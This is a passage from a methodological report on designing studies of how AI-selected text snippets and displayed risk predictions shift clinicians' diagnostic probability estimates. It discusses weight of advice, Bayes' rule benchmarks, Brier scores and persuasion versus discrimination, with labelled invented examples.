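Seeing a predicted probability before the text might change how annotators interpret it. *Information search and information distortion in the diagnosis of an ambiguous presentation* (2009) describes research in which people distorted new information to preserve an earlier preference, though generally less so when the information was more diagnostic. An X-ray report that could mean either collapsed lung tissue or pneumonia may look more like pneumonia to someone who has just seen a predicted pneumonia risk of 70%.

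### Adding a prediction, then an explanation

Two studies of medical images separated the effect of a prediction from that of an explanation by adding them one at a time. The explanations showed which parts of an image had influenced the model, not evidence from a patient's notes.

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), asked nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar to estimate how far along a pregnancy was from ultrasound images of the fetal head. Each clinician judged 65 images without help. At least 24 hours later, they judged the same images with a model's prediction, which was a range of about two weeks. After at least another 24 hours, they judged them again with both the prediction and an explanation, which matched highlighted regions of the image to regions of training images.

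| | No AI | Prediction | Prediction and explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Estimates within the model's range | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Clinicians' confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |

The prediction reduced the average error by about eight days. The explanation reduced it by a further 1.4 days, which could easily be chance. The ten clinicians' individual changes give a 95% confidence interval from an improvement of 4.5 days to a worsening of 1.7 days. The explanation also made little difference to how far clinicians moved toward the model's estimate. Their average weight of advice was 0.65 without it and 0.71 with it.

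Nicolson and colleagues also measured whether clinicians relied on the model appropriately. They counted reliance as appropriate if a clinician moved toward the model's estimate when it was closer to the truth than the clinician's own first estimate, or did not move toward it when it was further away. Reliance was appropriate for 66% of images with the prediction and 69% with the explanation, but this difference could also be due to chance. When clinicians relied on the model inappropriately after seeing explanations, they ignored a better estimate about twice as often as they followed a worse one.

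Individual clinicians' results differed widely from the average. Adding the explanation reduced the error of six clinicians, by up to 7.1 days, and increased the error of the other four, by up to 4.6 days. One clinician's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98%, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Clinicians who rated the explanations as more helpful tended to improve more (correlation between helpfulness ratings and change in error −0.74). Nothing the researchers had recorded beforehand, including age and experience, predicted who would benefit. Some of this variation must be ordinary inconsistency, but how much is unknown because no one repeated the task with the AI's output unchanged.

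The fixed sequence is another problem, because clinicians saw the explanations only on their third pass through the same images. The task was also unfamiliar, since sonographers normally measure the fetus and consult a growth chart instead of judging its age by eye. They may therefore have relied on the model more than they would in their usual work.

In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues asked 35 neurosurgeons, more than half of them in training, to decide from brain scans whether a tumour was a glioblastoma, the most aggressive grade of glioma, or a lower-grade glioma. For each of 25 scans, the surgeons answered alone, then after seeing the AI's prediction, and again after seeing a colour map of the regions that had influenced it, all in one sitting. Average accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the prediction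 and 88.5% with the colour map. Only the first increase was statistically significant. Surgeons changed their answers only when the AI disagreed with them, and their final accuracy was close to the AI's own 88%, so most of the improvement probably came from adopting its answers.

Of the 6-point gain, from 82.5% to 88.5%, 5.2 points came before any surgeon saw an explanation. A study that compared only the first and last answers would have attributed the whole gain to an AI with explanations. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. They cite the 6-point gain as an example of a positive effect on decisions, though they say elsewhere that the explanation added no significant improvement. The other evidence they found is weak. They rated about 60% of the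 studies as having a high risk of bias, and the median study had 10 clinicians.

Neither imaging study measured the effect of an explanation on its own, because neither had a condition with an explanation and no prediction. Once a prediction has changed clinicians' answers, there is less for an explanation to change. The lack of such a condition matters little for a colour map, which is of no use without the prediction it explains. A text snippet can be useful on its own because it contains information about the patient, so a study of snippets needs a condition that shows them without probabilities.

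### How clinicians interpret a displayed figure

Branch, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?*, tested how radiologists use numbers from software that looks for breast cancer. They asked 28 radiologists to estimate the probability of cancer without seeing the mammogram. They told the radiologists how common cancer was among the patients, how often the software detected a cancer, how often it raised a false alarm, and whether it had flagged the mammogram.

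Suppose that the software flags every woman who has cancer and 5% of the women who don't. If 5 in 1,000 women have cancer, it flags those 5 and about 50 others, so a flagged woman has a 9% chance of cancer. If 50 in 1,000 have cancer, her chance is 51%.

The radiologists' estimates were on average 30 percentage points too high, and the prevalence of cancer had no significant effect on them. They took the false-alarm rate into account only when the software had flagged the mammogram. They gave estimates above zero even when software that never missed a cancer had cleared the mammogram. The exercise was artificial, since each radiologist had only a few minutes and no image to look at, but it shows that researchers can't assume clinicians will interpret a displayed figure as its designers intended.

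An intensive care system's votes are also easy to misread. A vote of 40% with a baseline of 20% means that the snippet raises the log odds by 1. A clinician who put the probability at 60% before considering the snippet should therefore raise the estimate to 80%. But someone who reads 40% as the model's estimate for the patient may lower their own. The odds ratio, here 2.7, is more useful because it does not depend on the baseline, though clinicians may find it harder to use.

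### Three meanings of confidence

The word "confidence" can refer to the generated text, the diagnosis or the clinician's judgement. A language model might give the words "The patient has a history of heart failure" an average log probability close to the maximum of zero. This high value is some evidence that the statement matches the notes, but it is not the probability that the patient has heart failure now. The risk model might put that probability at 40%. The clinician might put it at 35%, and hold that estimate firmly or tentatively.

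In the confidence-ordered arm of the intensive care study, the model's confidence in its wording determined the order of the snippets, but the probabilities on the annotators' screens were for the diagnosis. Nicolson and colleagues measured the clinicians' own confidence, which can rise without any gain in accuracy. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study in which explanations increased confidence in both correct and incorrect predictions.

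Clinicians who see "confidence: 95%" beside a snippet may mistake the system's confidence in the wording for the probability of disease. Researchers can prevent this by hiding this score and labelling any risk figure in full, for example "predicted risk of pneumonia in the next 48 hours".

### A fixed set in random order

To measure the effect of the text, researchers can choose a fixed set of snippets for each case and show all of them, in random order, to every annotator who will see text. With six snippets, six orders are enough for each snippet to appear once in every position. These annotators then all read the same text, none of them decides when to stop, and the effect of order averages out. Researchers should remove near-duplicates before choosing the set, and record the order each annotator saw. If the evidence is mixed, they can then check whether estimates were lower when the opposing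 snippets came last.

This design does not test the ranking, which in a real product determines what busy clinicians see. To test it, researchers can randomly assign annotators to different ranking rules, let them stop reading when they like, and compare their second estimates. The result combines the effects of which snippets are selected, their order, and when annotators stop reading. A hospital choosing between rankings would want to know this combined effect. To isolate the effect of selection, researchers can show the top three snippets from each ranking in random order and require annotators to read all three.

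The software should record which snippets appeared on the screen, for how long, and whether a risk figure was visible at the time. One clinician in the study by Nicolson and colleagues stopped revealing the predictions, writing that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". That clinician's average error rose by 4.4 days. Without the comment, it would have looked as though the clinician had seen the predictions and rejected them. The main analysis should still compare annotators by assigned condition, because those who choose to read more may differ from those who don't, but the log can help explain the result.

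Researchers can also control when the figures appear. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* (Otgaar, De Beuf and colleagues, 2024) describes linear sequential unmasking, a procedure in which forensic scientists examine the evidence and form an opinion before they learn anything else about the case. In a snippet study, annotators would read the text, give a second estimate, see the risk figure and then give a third. The figure could not affect the second estimate because annotators would not have seen it yet. But this procedure measures the figure's effect only on people who have already read the text, not on people who see both together.

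### Crossing text with displayed probability

In a two-by-two design, researchers randomly assign each session to show the snippets, the risk figure, both, or neither. The conditions without the risk figure must hide the votes beside the snippets as well as the overall risk. Annotators in every condition give a second estimate after a similar amount of time, and those without real snippets could see sham evidence instead.

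The table shows hypothetical average shifts in log odds for patients whose snippets and predicted risk both favour the diagnosis.

| | No snippets | Snippets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No figure | +0.10 | +0.60 |
| Figure | +0.50 | +0.80 |

The +0.10 is the effect of looking at the case again. Snippets add 0.50 without a figure (0.60 − 0.10) but only 0.30 with one (0.80 − 0.50), so the interaction is −0.20 (0.30 − 0.50). Every session in the intensive care study belonged to the bottom-right cell. A study with only that cell would find a shift of 0.80 but could not separate the effects of the text, the figure and the second look. The two imaging studies covered every cell except the top-right one, which shows the effect of the text without the figure.

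A negative interaction means that the snippets and the displayed probability overlap, so annotators who see one respond less to the other. Some overlap is desirable because the model calculates the probability from the snippets. An annotator who fully accepts the probability has already accounted for that evidence and should not count it again.

If the interaction is zero, the two effects add up. Annotators could then be double counting, or they may be responding reasonably to details in the text that the model weighed badly. A positive interaction is more worrying. If the bottom-right cell were +1.30, snippets would add 0.80 with a displayed probability and 0.50 without one. The probability might make ambiguous text look more convincing, or the text might make annotators trust the probability more.

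Researchers should choose the scale for the interaction before seeing the results, because an interaction can appear on one scale and not on another. Suppose annotators start at 50%, and the text and the figure each add 1 to the log odds. Either one alone raises the estimate to 73%, and both together raise it to 88%. The interaction is zero in log odds but −8 in percentage points, because the same increase in log odds adds fewer percentage points as the estimate approaches 100%.

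The interaction is also harder to measure than the average effect of the snippets. With equal numbers in the four conditions, its standard error is twice as large, so measuring it equally precisely takes four times as many sessions. A small study may be able to show that snippets change estimates, but not whether a displayed probability alters their effect.

If the same annotator works in several conditions, what they see for one patient may affect how they judge the next. *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning* reports an experiment in which physicians received diagnostic suggestions for one of two patients. The physicians changed their initial diagnosis in 50% of cases with suggestions and 47% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But they changed it more often across both cases when the suggestions came with the first patient, which the researchers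 interpret as a sign that those suggestions also affected how physicians judged the second.

With few annotators, researchers can limit this problem by showing the probabilities to some annotators for every patient and to the others for none, while varying the snippets from patient to patient. No annotator then carries a habit of consulting the probabilities into a session without them. This design measures the effect of the snippets more precisely than the effect of the probabilities, because only the snippets vary within each annotator.

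## Calculating the direction and size of the shift

Annotators give two estimates for each patient, and the same estimates can look like no change, a large change or an improvement, depending on how researchers summarise them. The example below uses ten invented patients to show why. For each one, an annotator estimated the probability of pneumonia, read one snippet and estimated it again.

| Patient | First estimate | Second estimate | Shift in percentage points | Shift in log odds | Pneumonia? |
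| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 20% | 50% | +30 | +1.39 | Yes |
| B | 10% | 20% | +10 | +0.81 | No |
| C | 50% | 80% | +30 | +1.39 | Yes |
| D | 60% | 40% | −20 | −0.81 | No |
| E | 80% | 50% | −30 | −1.39 | No |
| F | 40% | 40% | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| G | 20% | 20% | 0 | 0 | No |
| H | 80% | 60% | −20 | −0.98 | Yes |
| I | 10% | 40% | +30 | +1.79 | No |
| J | 5% | 1% | −4 | −1.65 | No |

### Moves between levels

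The simplest summary is a transition table, which shows how many estimates moved from each level to each of the others. Here "unlikely" means below 30% and "very likely" means above 70%.

| First estimate | Second: unlikely | Second: somewhat likely | Second: very likely | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unlikely | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Somewhat likely | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Very likely | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
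| Total | 3 | 6 | 1 | 10 |

Five of the ten estimates changed level, three upward and two downward, whereas eight of the percentages changed, four in each direction. Totals alone would hide some of these changes. The number of "very likely" estimates fell from two to one because two patients left that level and a third entered it.

On the three-level scale, an estimate that starts at "unlikely" can only rise or stay the same, so when the annotator lowered patient J from 5% to 1%, the scale showed no change. Half of the invented patients started at "unlikely" and only two at "very likely", so even annotators who chose their second answers at random would probably produce more rises than falls. Estimates that started in the middle can move either way, so comparing directions among them is fairer. In the intensive care study, that leaves only three changes, two upward and one downward.

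McInerney and colleagues list the eight changes but not the starting levels of the other 166 estimates, so readers can't build the full table. Future studies should publish it, because it takes little space and lets readers calculate the other measures for a three-level scale.

### Signed and absolute shifts

The mean signed shift is the average of the shifts with their plus and minus signs kept. For the ten patients, it is 26 divided by 10, or +2.6 percentage points. The mean absolute shift, which ignores the signs, is 17.4 points. Annotators changed their estimates a good deal after seeing the snippets, but the rises and falls nearly cancelled out, so the signed mean alone makes the effect look too small.

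A good system may produce a mean signed shift near zero, because useful snippets should raise some estimates and lower others. The mean absolute shift will be above zero even if the snippets are worthless, because random inconsistency in clinicians' estimates can only increase it. It therefore has little meaning until researchers subtract the mean absolute shift in a group that saw sham evidence.

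Researchers can also average the changes in scale steps. The eight changes in the intensive care study total 10 steps if direction is ignored, and a net rise of 8 steps if decreases are subtracted from increases. Averaged across all 174 estimates, the net rise is about 0.05 of a step. This calculation assumes that going from "unlikely" to "somewhat likely" is as large a change as going from "somewhat likely" to "very likely", which nobody checked.

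In log odds, the mean signed shift for the invented patients is +0.05 and the mean absolute shift is 1.02. Log odds give more weight than percentage points do to changes near 0% or 100%. Patient J's estimate fell by only 4 points, to 1%, but in log odds this is a larger shift than patient C's 30-point rise, so patient J's snippet counts as stronger evidence. This is appropriate if the annotator meant 1% and not just "very low". If the annotator had typed 2%, the mean signed shift would have more than doubled, to +0.12. Researchers who use log odds should therefore check whether a few answers near 0% or 100% account for the result.

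### Weight of advice

When the annotator sees a number from the model, researchers can ask how far the estimate moved toward it:

weight of advice = (second estimate − first estimate) / (model's estimate − first estimate)

Suppose an annotator's first estimate is 20%, the model's estimate is 60% and the annotator moves to 40%. The weight of advice is the annotator's 20-point shift divided by the 40-point gap between the first estimate and the model's, or 0.50. In log odds, the annotator moves from −1.39 to −0.41 and the model's estimate is +0.41, so the weight is 0.98 divided by 1.79, or about 0.55. The results differ because 40% is halfway between 20% and 60% in percentage points but past the halfway point in log odds, which is 38%. Researchers need to state which scale they used.

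Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022), in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, trace the measure to a 1997 experiment by Harvey and Fischer. Participants estimated the number of infected cattle in Britain from a map, then saw other people's supposed estimates. The weights they gave to those estimates were mostly between 0.2 and 0.3. Psychologists usually take a weight below 0.5 to mean that people undervalue advice, because averaging the estimates of two equally good judges tends to reduce error. That benchmark does not apply to a clinician and a model, since one may be much more accurate than the other. People do adjust somewhat for the quality of advice. In a general knowledge task that Pálfi and colleagues describe, the average weight was 0.52 for good advisers and 0.26 for poor ones.

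The measure requires a first estimate because, as *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) points out, a final estimate can be close to the model's whether the person moved a long way or agreed with the model from the beginning.

It also breaks down when the first estimate is already close to the model's, as the following invented answers show.

| First estimate | Model's estimate | Second estimate | Weight of advice |
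| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 60% | 40% | 0.50 |
| 20% | 60% | 20% | 0 |
| 20% | 60% | 10% | −0.25 |
| 20% | 60% | 70% | 1.25 |
| 58% | 60% | 63% | 2.50 |
| 60% | 60% | 70% | Undefined |

The five defined weights average 0.80, but the average falls to 0.38 without the fifth row, where the annotator went from 58% to 63%, a change small enough to be rounding. The 0.80 average is therefore weak evidence that annotators moved most of the way to the model's estimate. Nicolson and colleagues dealt with this problem by excluding cases in which the clinician's first estimate was already within a week of the model's.

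Some researchers instead set negative weights to 0 and weights above 1 to 1. The average of the five is then 0.50, but this treats the annotator who moved away from the model as if they had ignored it, and the one who overshot as if they had adopted its figure. It is better to weight each answer by its squared distance from the model's estimate, which is equivalent to fitting a straight line through zero to the shifts and distances. This gives 0.38 without excluding the fifth row.

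*Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena* (Rebholz, Biella and Hutter, 2024) replaces the ratio with a regression that treats the first estimate and the advice as separate influences on the second estimate and lets their weights vary. Regression can also handle several sources of advice. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026), 69 people made forecasts about city services and then saw recommendations from two AI systems. In the fitted regression, the person's own first judgement had about a third of the weight in the final forecast, and the two systems shared the rest. Researchers could use the same method to separate the influence of an overall risk from that of a vote beside a snippet, provided the two figures differ enough across patients.

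Advice can also change people's confidence when its weight is low. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015) reports six experiments in which people often kept their first estimate when the advice was close to it, but became more confident. Similarly, a snippet that confirms a clinician's estimate of 50% could leave it unchanged but make the clinician less willing to order another test. In the experiments, the weight also fell when the advice was very far from the first estimate, even though people changed their estimates more in absolute terms. Two versions of a system can therefore differ in weight of advice just because one gives advice that is further from clinicians' first estimates.

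### When the text has no number

Researchers cannot calculate a weight of advice for a sentence such as "Basal cell skin ca." because it contains no probability to use in the denominator. If the screen also shows a predicted risk, they can calculate a weight of advice for that risk, but it will not measure how annotators responded to the sentence.

An independent panel of clinicians could supply the missing number. One method is to have the panel read the same record and snippet and estimate the probability of the diagnosis, and to use the median estimate as the advice. This can give a misleading result if the panel and the annotator disagree about the rest of the record. Suppose the snippet moves the panel from 40% to 60%, which implies a likelihood ratio of 2.25. An annotator who starts at 20% and gives the snippet the same weight moves to 36%. The weight of advice is only 0.40 when measured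 against the panel's 60%, so the annotator seems to have discounted the snippet even though both judged it equally strong.

Researchers would do better to ask the panel for both estimates and add its shift in log odds to the annotator's first estimate. The result is the target for the annotator's second estimate. The panel should not see the annotators' answers or the model's predictions.

The intensive care system's score for each snippet is another possible measure of the shift the snippet deserves, since in principle the score is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. But those scores were probably inflated. If a snippet deserved a shift of 1.39 and the system gave it a score of 10, an annotator who shifted by exactly 1.39 would appear to have made only 14% of the deserved shift.

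Researchers could correct inflated scores with data from patients the model has not seen. They would group snippets with similar scores and count how often snippets from each group appear in patients with and without the diagnosis. If snippets that score between 9 and 11 for pneumonia appear in 12% of patients with pneumonia and 3% of the others, their likelihood ratio is 4, even if the model's score implies a different ratio. This method requires many patients and reliable diagnoses, and it gives every snippet in a group the same likelihood ratio.

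A third option is to match the text to a finding with a published likelihood ratio, such as atrial fibrillation in breathless patients. This works for common findings, but it discards details such as whether the finding is new. None of the three options accounts for what a particular annotator already knew.

### Comparing the shift with Bayes' rule

If a panel has assigned a likelihood ratio to each of the ten snippets, Bayes' rule gives the second estimate that would follow from each annotator's first estimate.

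| Patient | Panel's likelihood ratio | Ratio the annotator in effect applied | Second estimate by Bayes' rule | Actual second estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 4 | 4 | 50% | 50% |
| B | 4 | 2.25 | 31% | 20% |
| C | 2 | 4 | 67% | 80% |
| D | 0.5 | 0.44 | 43% | 40% |
| E | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% | 50% |
| F | 2 | 1 | 57% | 40% |
| G | 1 | 1 | 20% | 20% |
| H | 0.5 | 0.38 | 67% | 60% |
| I | 2 | 6 | 18% | 40% |
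| J | 0.2 | 0.19 | 1% | 1% |

Patients F and G both have a shift of zero, but only G's is justified. The annotator for patient F either missed the evidence or had already used it. The annotator for patient I overreacted the most, treating a weak snippet as fairly strong evidence.

To average the gaps, researchers need to reverse the sign when the evidence lowers the probability, as Brush and colleagues did for negative test results. Otherwise an excessive rise and an excessive fall cancel out. In the nine cases where the evidence favoured one direction, annotators overshot the benchmark by an average of only 0.11 in log odds. But the average gap, ignoring direction, was 0.39, so individual responses were less accurate than their average. The medical students' results also depended on the diagnosis. Those without special instruction fell short of the benchmark by 3.1 percentage points on the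 three diagnoses they had read about and by 7.9 points on a new one, pneumonia.

### The script concordance test

Medical educators have measured changes in judgement for decades with the script concordance test. "Scripts" are networks of knowledge about diseases that clinicians are thought to use when they interpret a finding. *Script Concordance Tests* (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008) describes the test's three-part questions. A question for this purpose might read, "If you were thinking of pneumonia, and then found that the patient has trouble swallowing, how would that affect the diagnosis?" The clinician answers on a scale from −2 to +2, where 0 means no effect.

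An expert panel, usually of 10 to 20 clinicians, answers the same questions, and examinees earn credit according to how many panel members agree with them:

credit = panel members who chose that answer / panel members who chose the most popular answer

If 15 panel members choose −2, two choose −1 and one chooses 0, these answers earn 1, 0.13 and 0.07 points. The other two answers earn nothing. The test suits evidence snippets because its questions are about the effect of one new fact and don't require a single correct answer. There is some evidence that it measures clinical skill. In *Construct validity of script concordance testing*, 13 general practitioners averaged 70% and 105 students averaged 65%.

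The scoring has serious flaws, though. If eight panel members choose +1 and seven choose −1, a clinician who chooses −1 scores 0.88 of a point, while one who chooses 0, meaning the finding has no effect, scores nothing despite being closer to the majority. Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage (2013), in *Threats to validity in the use and interpretation of script concordance test*, also criticise reliability studies for generally ignoring how much panels vary. When they reanalysed an earlier test, they found that choosing 0 for every question would have beaten most of the examinees who used the scale as intended. They conclude that this scoring method cannot be recommended. It would be especially misleading in a snippet study, since an annotator who ignored every snippet could get a high score.

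The answer scale also needs care, because the labels that Fournier and colleagues suggest for diagnoses include both "very unlikely", which describes the final probability, and "more likely", which describes a change in probability. If a finding raises the probability of cancer from 2% to 10%, cancer has become more likely but is still unlikely, so clinicians who agree about this could choose different answers.

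Mehandru, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *ER-Reason*, kept the question format but changed the scoring. They wrote questions from the notes of real emergency patients to test language models, and two emergency physicians answered independently. The two gave exactly the same score only 52.6% of the time, and a third physician settled their disagreements. To compare a model with the physicians' final answers, the researchers used a weighted kappa:

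weighted kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The disagreement between two answers is the distance between them divided by 4, so +2 and +1 count as a disagreement of 0.25, and +2 and −2 as 1. A snippet study could compare annotators with a panel in the same way, and an annotator who always chose 0 would get a kappa of zero. The low exact agreement also suggests that the panel's likelihood ratios in the table above are imprecise.

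Before annotators judge any snippets, researchers could also use existing questions to check how the annotators respond to new facts. *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* presents a public set of 750 questions with answers from expert panels. *Medmarks* (2026) includes the set in a larger collection of medical tests for language models.

*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) provides a five-point scale for rating how well a language model revises its diagnoses. The scale could be adapted to rate annotators' written explanations, but nobody has yet tested whether raters agree when they use it. It also gives a score of 2 to both substantial overreaction and substantial underreaction, which a study of changed estimates needs to distinguish.

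### Whether the estimates got better

A shift can match the panel's judgement and still leave the estimate further from the truth. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, measures accuracy against the reference diagnosis:

Brier score = average of (estimate − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the estimated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the patient has the diagnosis and 0 if not, so lower scores are better. Patient A has pneumonia, so the first estimate of 20% scores (0.2 − 1)², or 0.64, and the second estimate of 50% scores 0.25. Across the ten patients, the average falls from 0.235 to 0.146. The first estimates were only slightly better than giving every patient the overall rate of 40%, which would have scored 0.24.

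The Brier score rewards honest estimates. An annotator who believes the probability is 30% can expect a score of 0.21 by reporting 30%, but a worse score of 0.25 by reporting 10%. However, the score is insensitive near the ends of the scale. Lowering the estimate for patient J from 5% to 1% improved the score by only 0.002, although the odds fell to about a fifth of their earlier value. For a rare but dangerous disease, researchers may prefer the logarithmic score, which penalises confident mistakes much more heavily.

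Counting helpful and harmful changes is easier to explain to clinicians. A change is helpful if it brings the estimate closer to the outcome and harmful if it moves it further away. The ten patients had five helpful changes (A, C, D, E and J), three harmful ones (B, H and I) and two unchanged estimates. A change of 1 point counts the same as a change of 50. A justified rise also counts as harmful if the patient turns out not to have the diagnosis, as with patient B.

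Many studies count only changes that cross a threshold, such as from "no pneumonia" to "pneumonia". If 50% or more counts as a diagnosis of pneumonia, two answers changed (A and D), and both changes were helpful. With a threshold of 40%, one change was helpful (A) and one was harmful (I). Researchers should therefore set the threshold before they see the data, preferably at the probability that would lead a clinician to order a test or start treatment.

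### Which measure to use

| Question | Measure | Result for the ten patients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How many estimates changed? | Share changed, with the transition table | 8 of 10, or 5 of 10 on three levels |
| Did estimates rise or fall overall? | Mean signed shift | +2.6 points, or +0.05 in log odds |
| How much did they change in either direction? | Mean absolute shift | 17.4 points, or 1.02 in log odds |
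| How far did annotators move toward a displayed figure? | Weight of advice | Not applicable, as no figure was shown |
| Did annotators respond in proportion to the evidence? | Gap from Bayes' rule | 0.11 too far on average |
| Were the new estimates more accurate? | Change in Brier score | Improved from 0.235 to 0.146 |
| How many patients' estimates got better or worse? | Helpful and harmful changes | 5 and 3 |

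With this many measures, at least one is likely to look favourable by chance, so researchers should name their main measure before collecting data. The mean absolute shift is a good choice for testing whether snippets change judgements at all, if there is a sham arm to compare it with. To show that the snippets help clinicians diagnose patients, the main measure should be the change in Brier score, also compared with the sham arm.

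## Separating persuasion from accuracy

A system can raise clinicians' estimates of how likely a diagnosis is without helping them tell who is ill. If every snippet makes pneumonia look a little more likely, estimates will rise for patients who have pneumonia and for patients who don't. Persuasion is the size of this general rise toward the diagnosis the snippets favour. Discrimination is how much more estimates rise for patients who have the condition than for patients who don't. Researchers can calculate both from the same estimates, but they need comparison groups to find out what caused the changes.

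### Two averages

The calculation starts by sorting patients according to the reference diagnosis and averaging the shifts in each group:

persuasion = (average shift when present + average shift when absent) / 2

discrimination = average shift when present − average shift when absent

Suppose 30 of 100 patients have pneumonia, and annotators start with an estimate of 30% for everyone. The table compares two invented systems.

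| | System A | System B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Second estimate, patients with pneumonia | 50% | 60% |
| Second estimate, patients without pneumonia | 50% | 20% |
| Persuasion | +20 points | +10 points |
| Discrimination | 0 points | 40 points |
| Brier score (0.21 before the snippets) | 0.25 | 0.08 |

Lower Brier scores are better, so system A made the estimates worse and system B made them much better. Yet the average estimate moved 20 points with system A and only 16 with system B. A researcher who measured only the size of the shifts would have ranked system A higher.

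When every first estimate equals the share of patients who have the diagnosis, as it does here, a simple formula connects discrimination with accuracy:

change in Brier score = average squared shift − 2p(1 − p) × discrimination

Here p is the share of patients with the diagnosis, and shifts are proportions, so 20 points is 0.2. The average squared shift can't be negative, so any shift adds to the Brier score, and only discrimination can offset that. System A's average squared shift is 0.2², or 0.04, and it has no discrimination, so its score rises by 0.04. System B's average squared shift adds 0.034, but its discrimination subtracts 0.42 × 0.4, or 0.168, so its score falls by 0.134. If first estimates vary, the formula is no longer exact, and researchers should calculate the Brier scores directly.

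For the ten invented patients used to illustrate the other measures, the average shift in estimates was +10 points for the four with pneumonia and −2.3 points for the six without. Persuasion was therefore +3.8 points and discrimination 12.3 points. Ten patients are far too few for a reliable figure, since removing the one patient without pneumonia whose estimate rose by 30 points would increase discrimination to 18.8 points.

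The intensive care study by McInerney and colleagues is hard to score in this way because so few estimates changed. Estimates rose by a net 2 scale steps for diagnoses that matched a later label and by a net 6 for the others. If about 40 of the 174 estimates concerned a diagnosis the patient had, which is plausible given how the researchers chose cases, the average rises are 0.05 and 0.04 of a step, and discrimination is almost zero. But two of the labels are doubtful. If they missed the patient with leukaemia and the one whose X-ray showed pneumonia, the averages become 0.12 and 0.02, and the system would appear to inform clinicians as well as persuade them.

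### When true evidence favours an absent diagnosis

Averages across patients are a fairer test of the reader or the system than the result for one patient. A justified rise in the reader's estimate can look like a mistake if the patient turns out not to have the diagnosis, but a reader who responds correctly to evidence will also lower some estimates, and the averages include both.

In the earlier heart failure example, the finding appears in the notes of 8 of the 20 patients with the condition and 8 of the 80 without it. A reader who follows Bayes' rule starts with a 20% probability that each patient has the condition and updates it as follows.

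| | Second estimate | Patients with heart failure | Patients without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finding in the notes | 50% | 8 | 8 |
| Finding not in the notes | 14% | 12 | 72 |
| Average shift | | +8.6 points | −2.1 points |

Among the 80 patients without heart failure, the average estimate falls because the small reductions for 72 outweigh the 30-point rises for the other 8. Discrimination is 10.7 points, and the Brier score improves from 0.160 to 0.143.

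Persuasion is +3.2 points even for this ideal reader, so zero is the wrong target. The formula for persuasion gives equal weight to patients with and without the diagnosis, although most patients in the example don't have it. Across all 100 patients, the average shift is exactly zero. If first estimates are right on average, second estimates should have the same average, and the persuasion to expect from an ideal reader is:

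expected persuasion = discrimination × (1 − 2p) / 2

For system B, this gives 40 × 0.2, or 8 points. The actual figure was 10, so 2 points were unjustified. For system A, expected persuasion is zero, so all 20 points were unjustified. If half the patients in a sample have the diagnosis, expected persuasion is zero at any level of discrimination. This makes the results easier to interpret, provided that annotators know the proportion.

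A system that retrieves only supporting evidence makes the ideal response difficult. It shows a true snippet for the 16 patients with the finding and nothing for the other 84. A reader who correctly raises the estimate to 50% for each of the 16 but leaves the other 84 at 20% ends with an average estimate of 24.8%, in a group where 20% have heart failure. The average is too high because the reader ignored the absence of a snippet, which was also evidence.

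People are poor at allowing for evidence they haven't seen. Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, showed some people the arguments for one side of a legal dispute and showed others, the "jurors", the arguments for both. The first group predicted how many jurors would favour the plaintiff. Their predictions leaned toward the side they had read, and they were more confident but generally less accurate than people who had seen both sides. A clinician who reads three snippets in favour of pneumonia is in a similar position, although the participants in this study were not judging patients.

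True evidence can therefore cause an unjustified rise, which researchers can measure by comparing the annotators' shifts with an independent panel's.

### Five comparison arms

Persuasion and discrimination describe how estimates changed, but not why. An annotator may revise an estimate because of the content of the snippets, a second look at the patient, or a screen that appears to contain important findings. Each comparison arm in the table isolates one of these possibilities or tests how easily the text misleads annotators.

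| Arm | What annotators see | Question it answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal extra time | The same record again, without snippets | Would a second look have had the same effect? |
| Random sentences | Sentences chosen by chance from the same record, displayed like snippets | Would any text from the record have had the same effect? |
| Shuffled explanations | Real snippets beside reasons or votes that belong to other snippets | Does the content of an explanation matter, or only its presence? |
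| One-sided true evidence | Accurate snippets in favour of a diagnosis the patient does not have | How far can selection alone mislead annotators? |
| Unsupported snippets | Statements that the record does not support | Do annotators check the source? |

Invented results for three arms show how the subtraction works, in percentage points.

| Arm | Shift when present | Shift when absent | Persuasion | Discrimination |
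| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal extra time | +3 | −1 | +1 | 4 |
| Random sentences | +5 | +3 | +4 | 2 |
| Model-selected snippets | +18 | +6 | +12 | 12 |

Sentences chosen by the model added 8 points of persuasion and 10 points of discrimination compared with random sentences. Random sentences raised estimates more than extra time did, but annotators who read them discriminated slightly less well, perhaps because they had less time for the rest of the record.

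The one-sided arm includes only patients who don't have the diagnosis, so it can't measure discrimination on its own. It measures how much clinicians' estimates rise when they should not. Unlike in trials that give clinicians wrong AI advice, nothing on the screen is false and the system doesn't suggest a diagnosis.

### The effect of a second look

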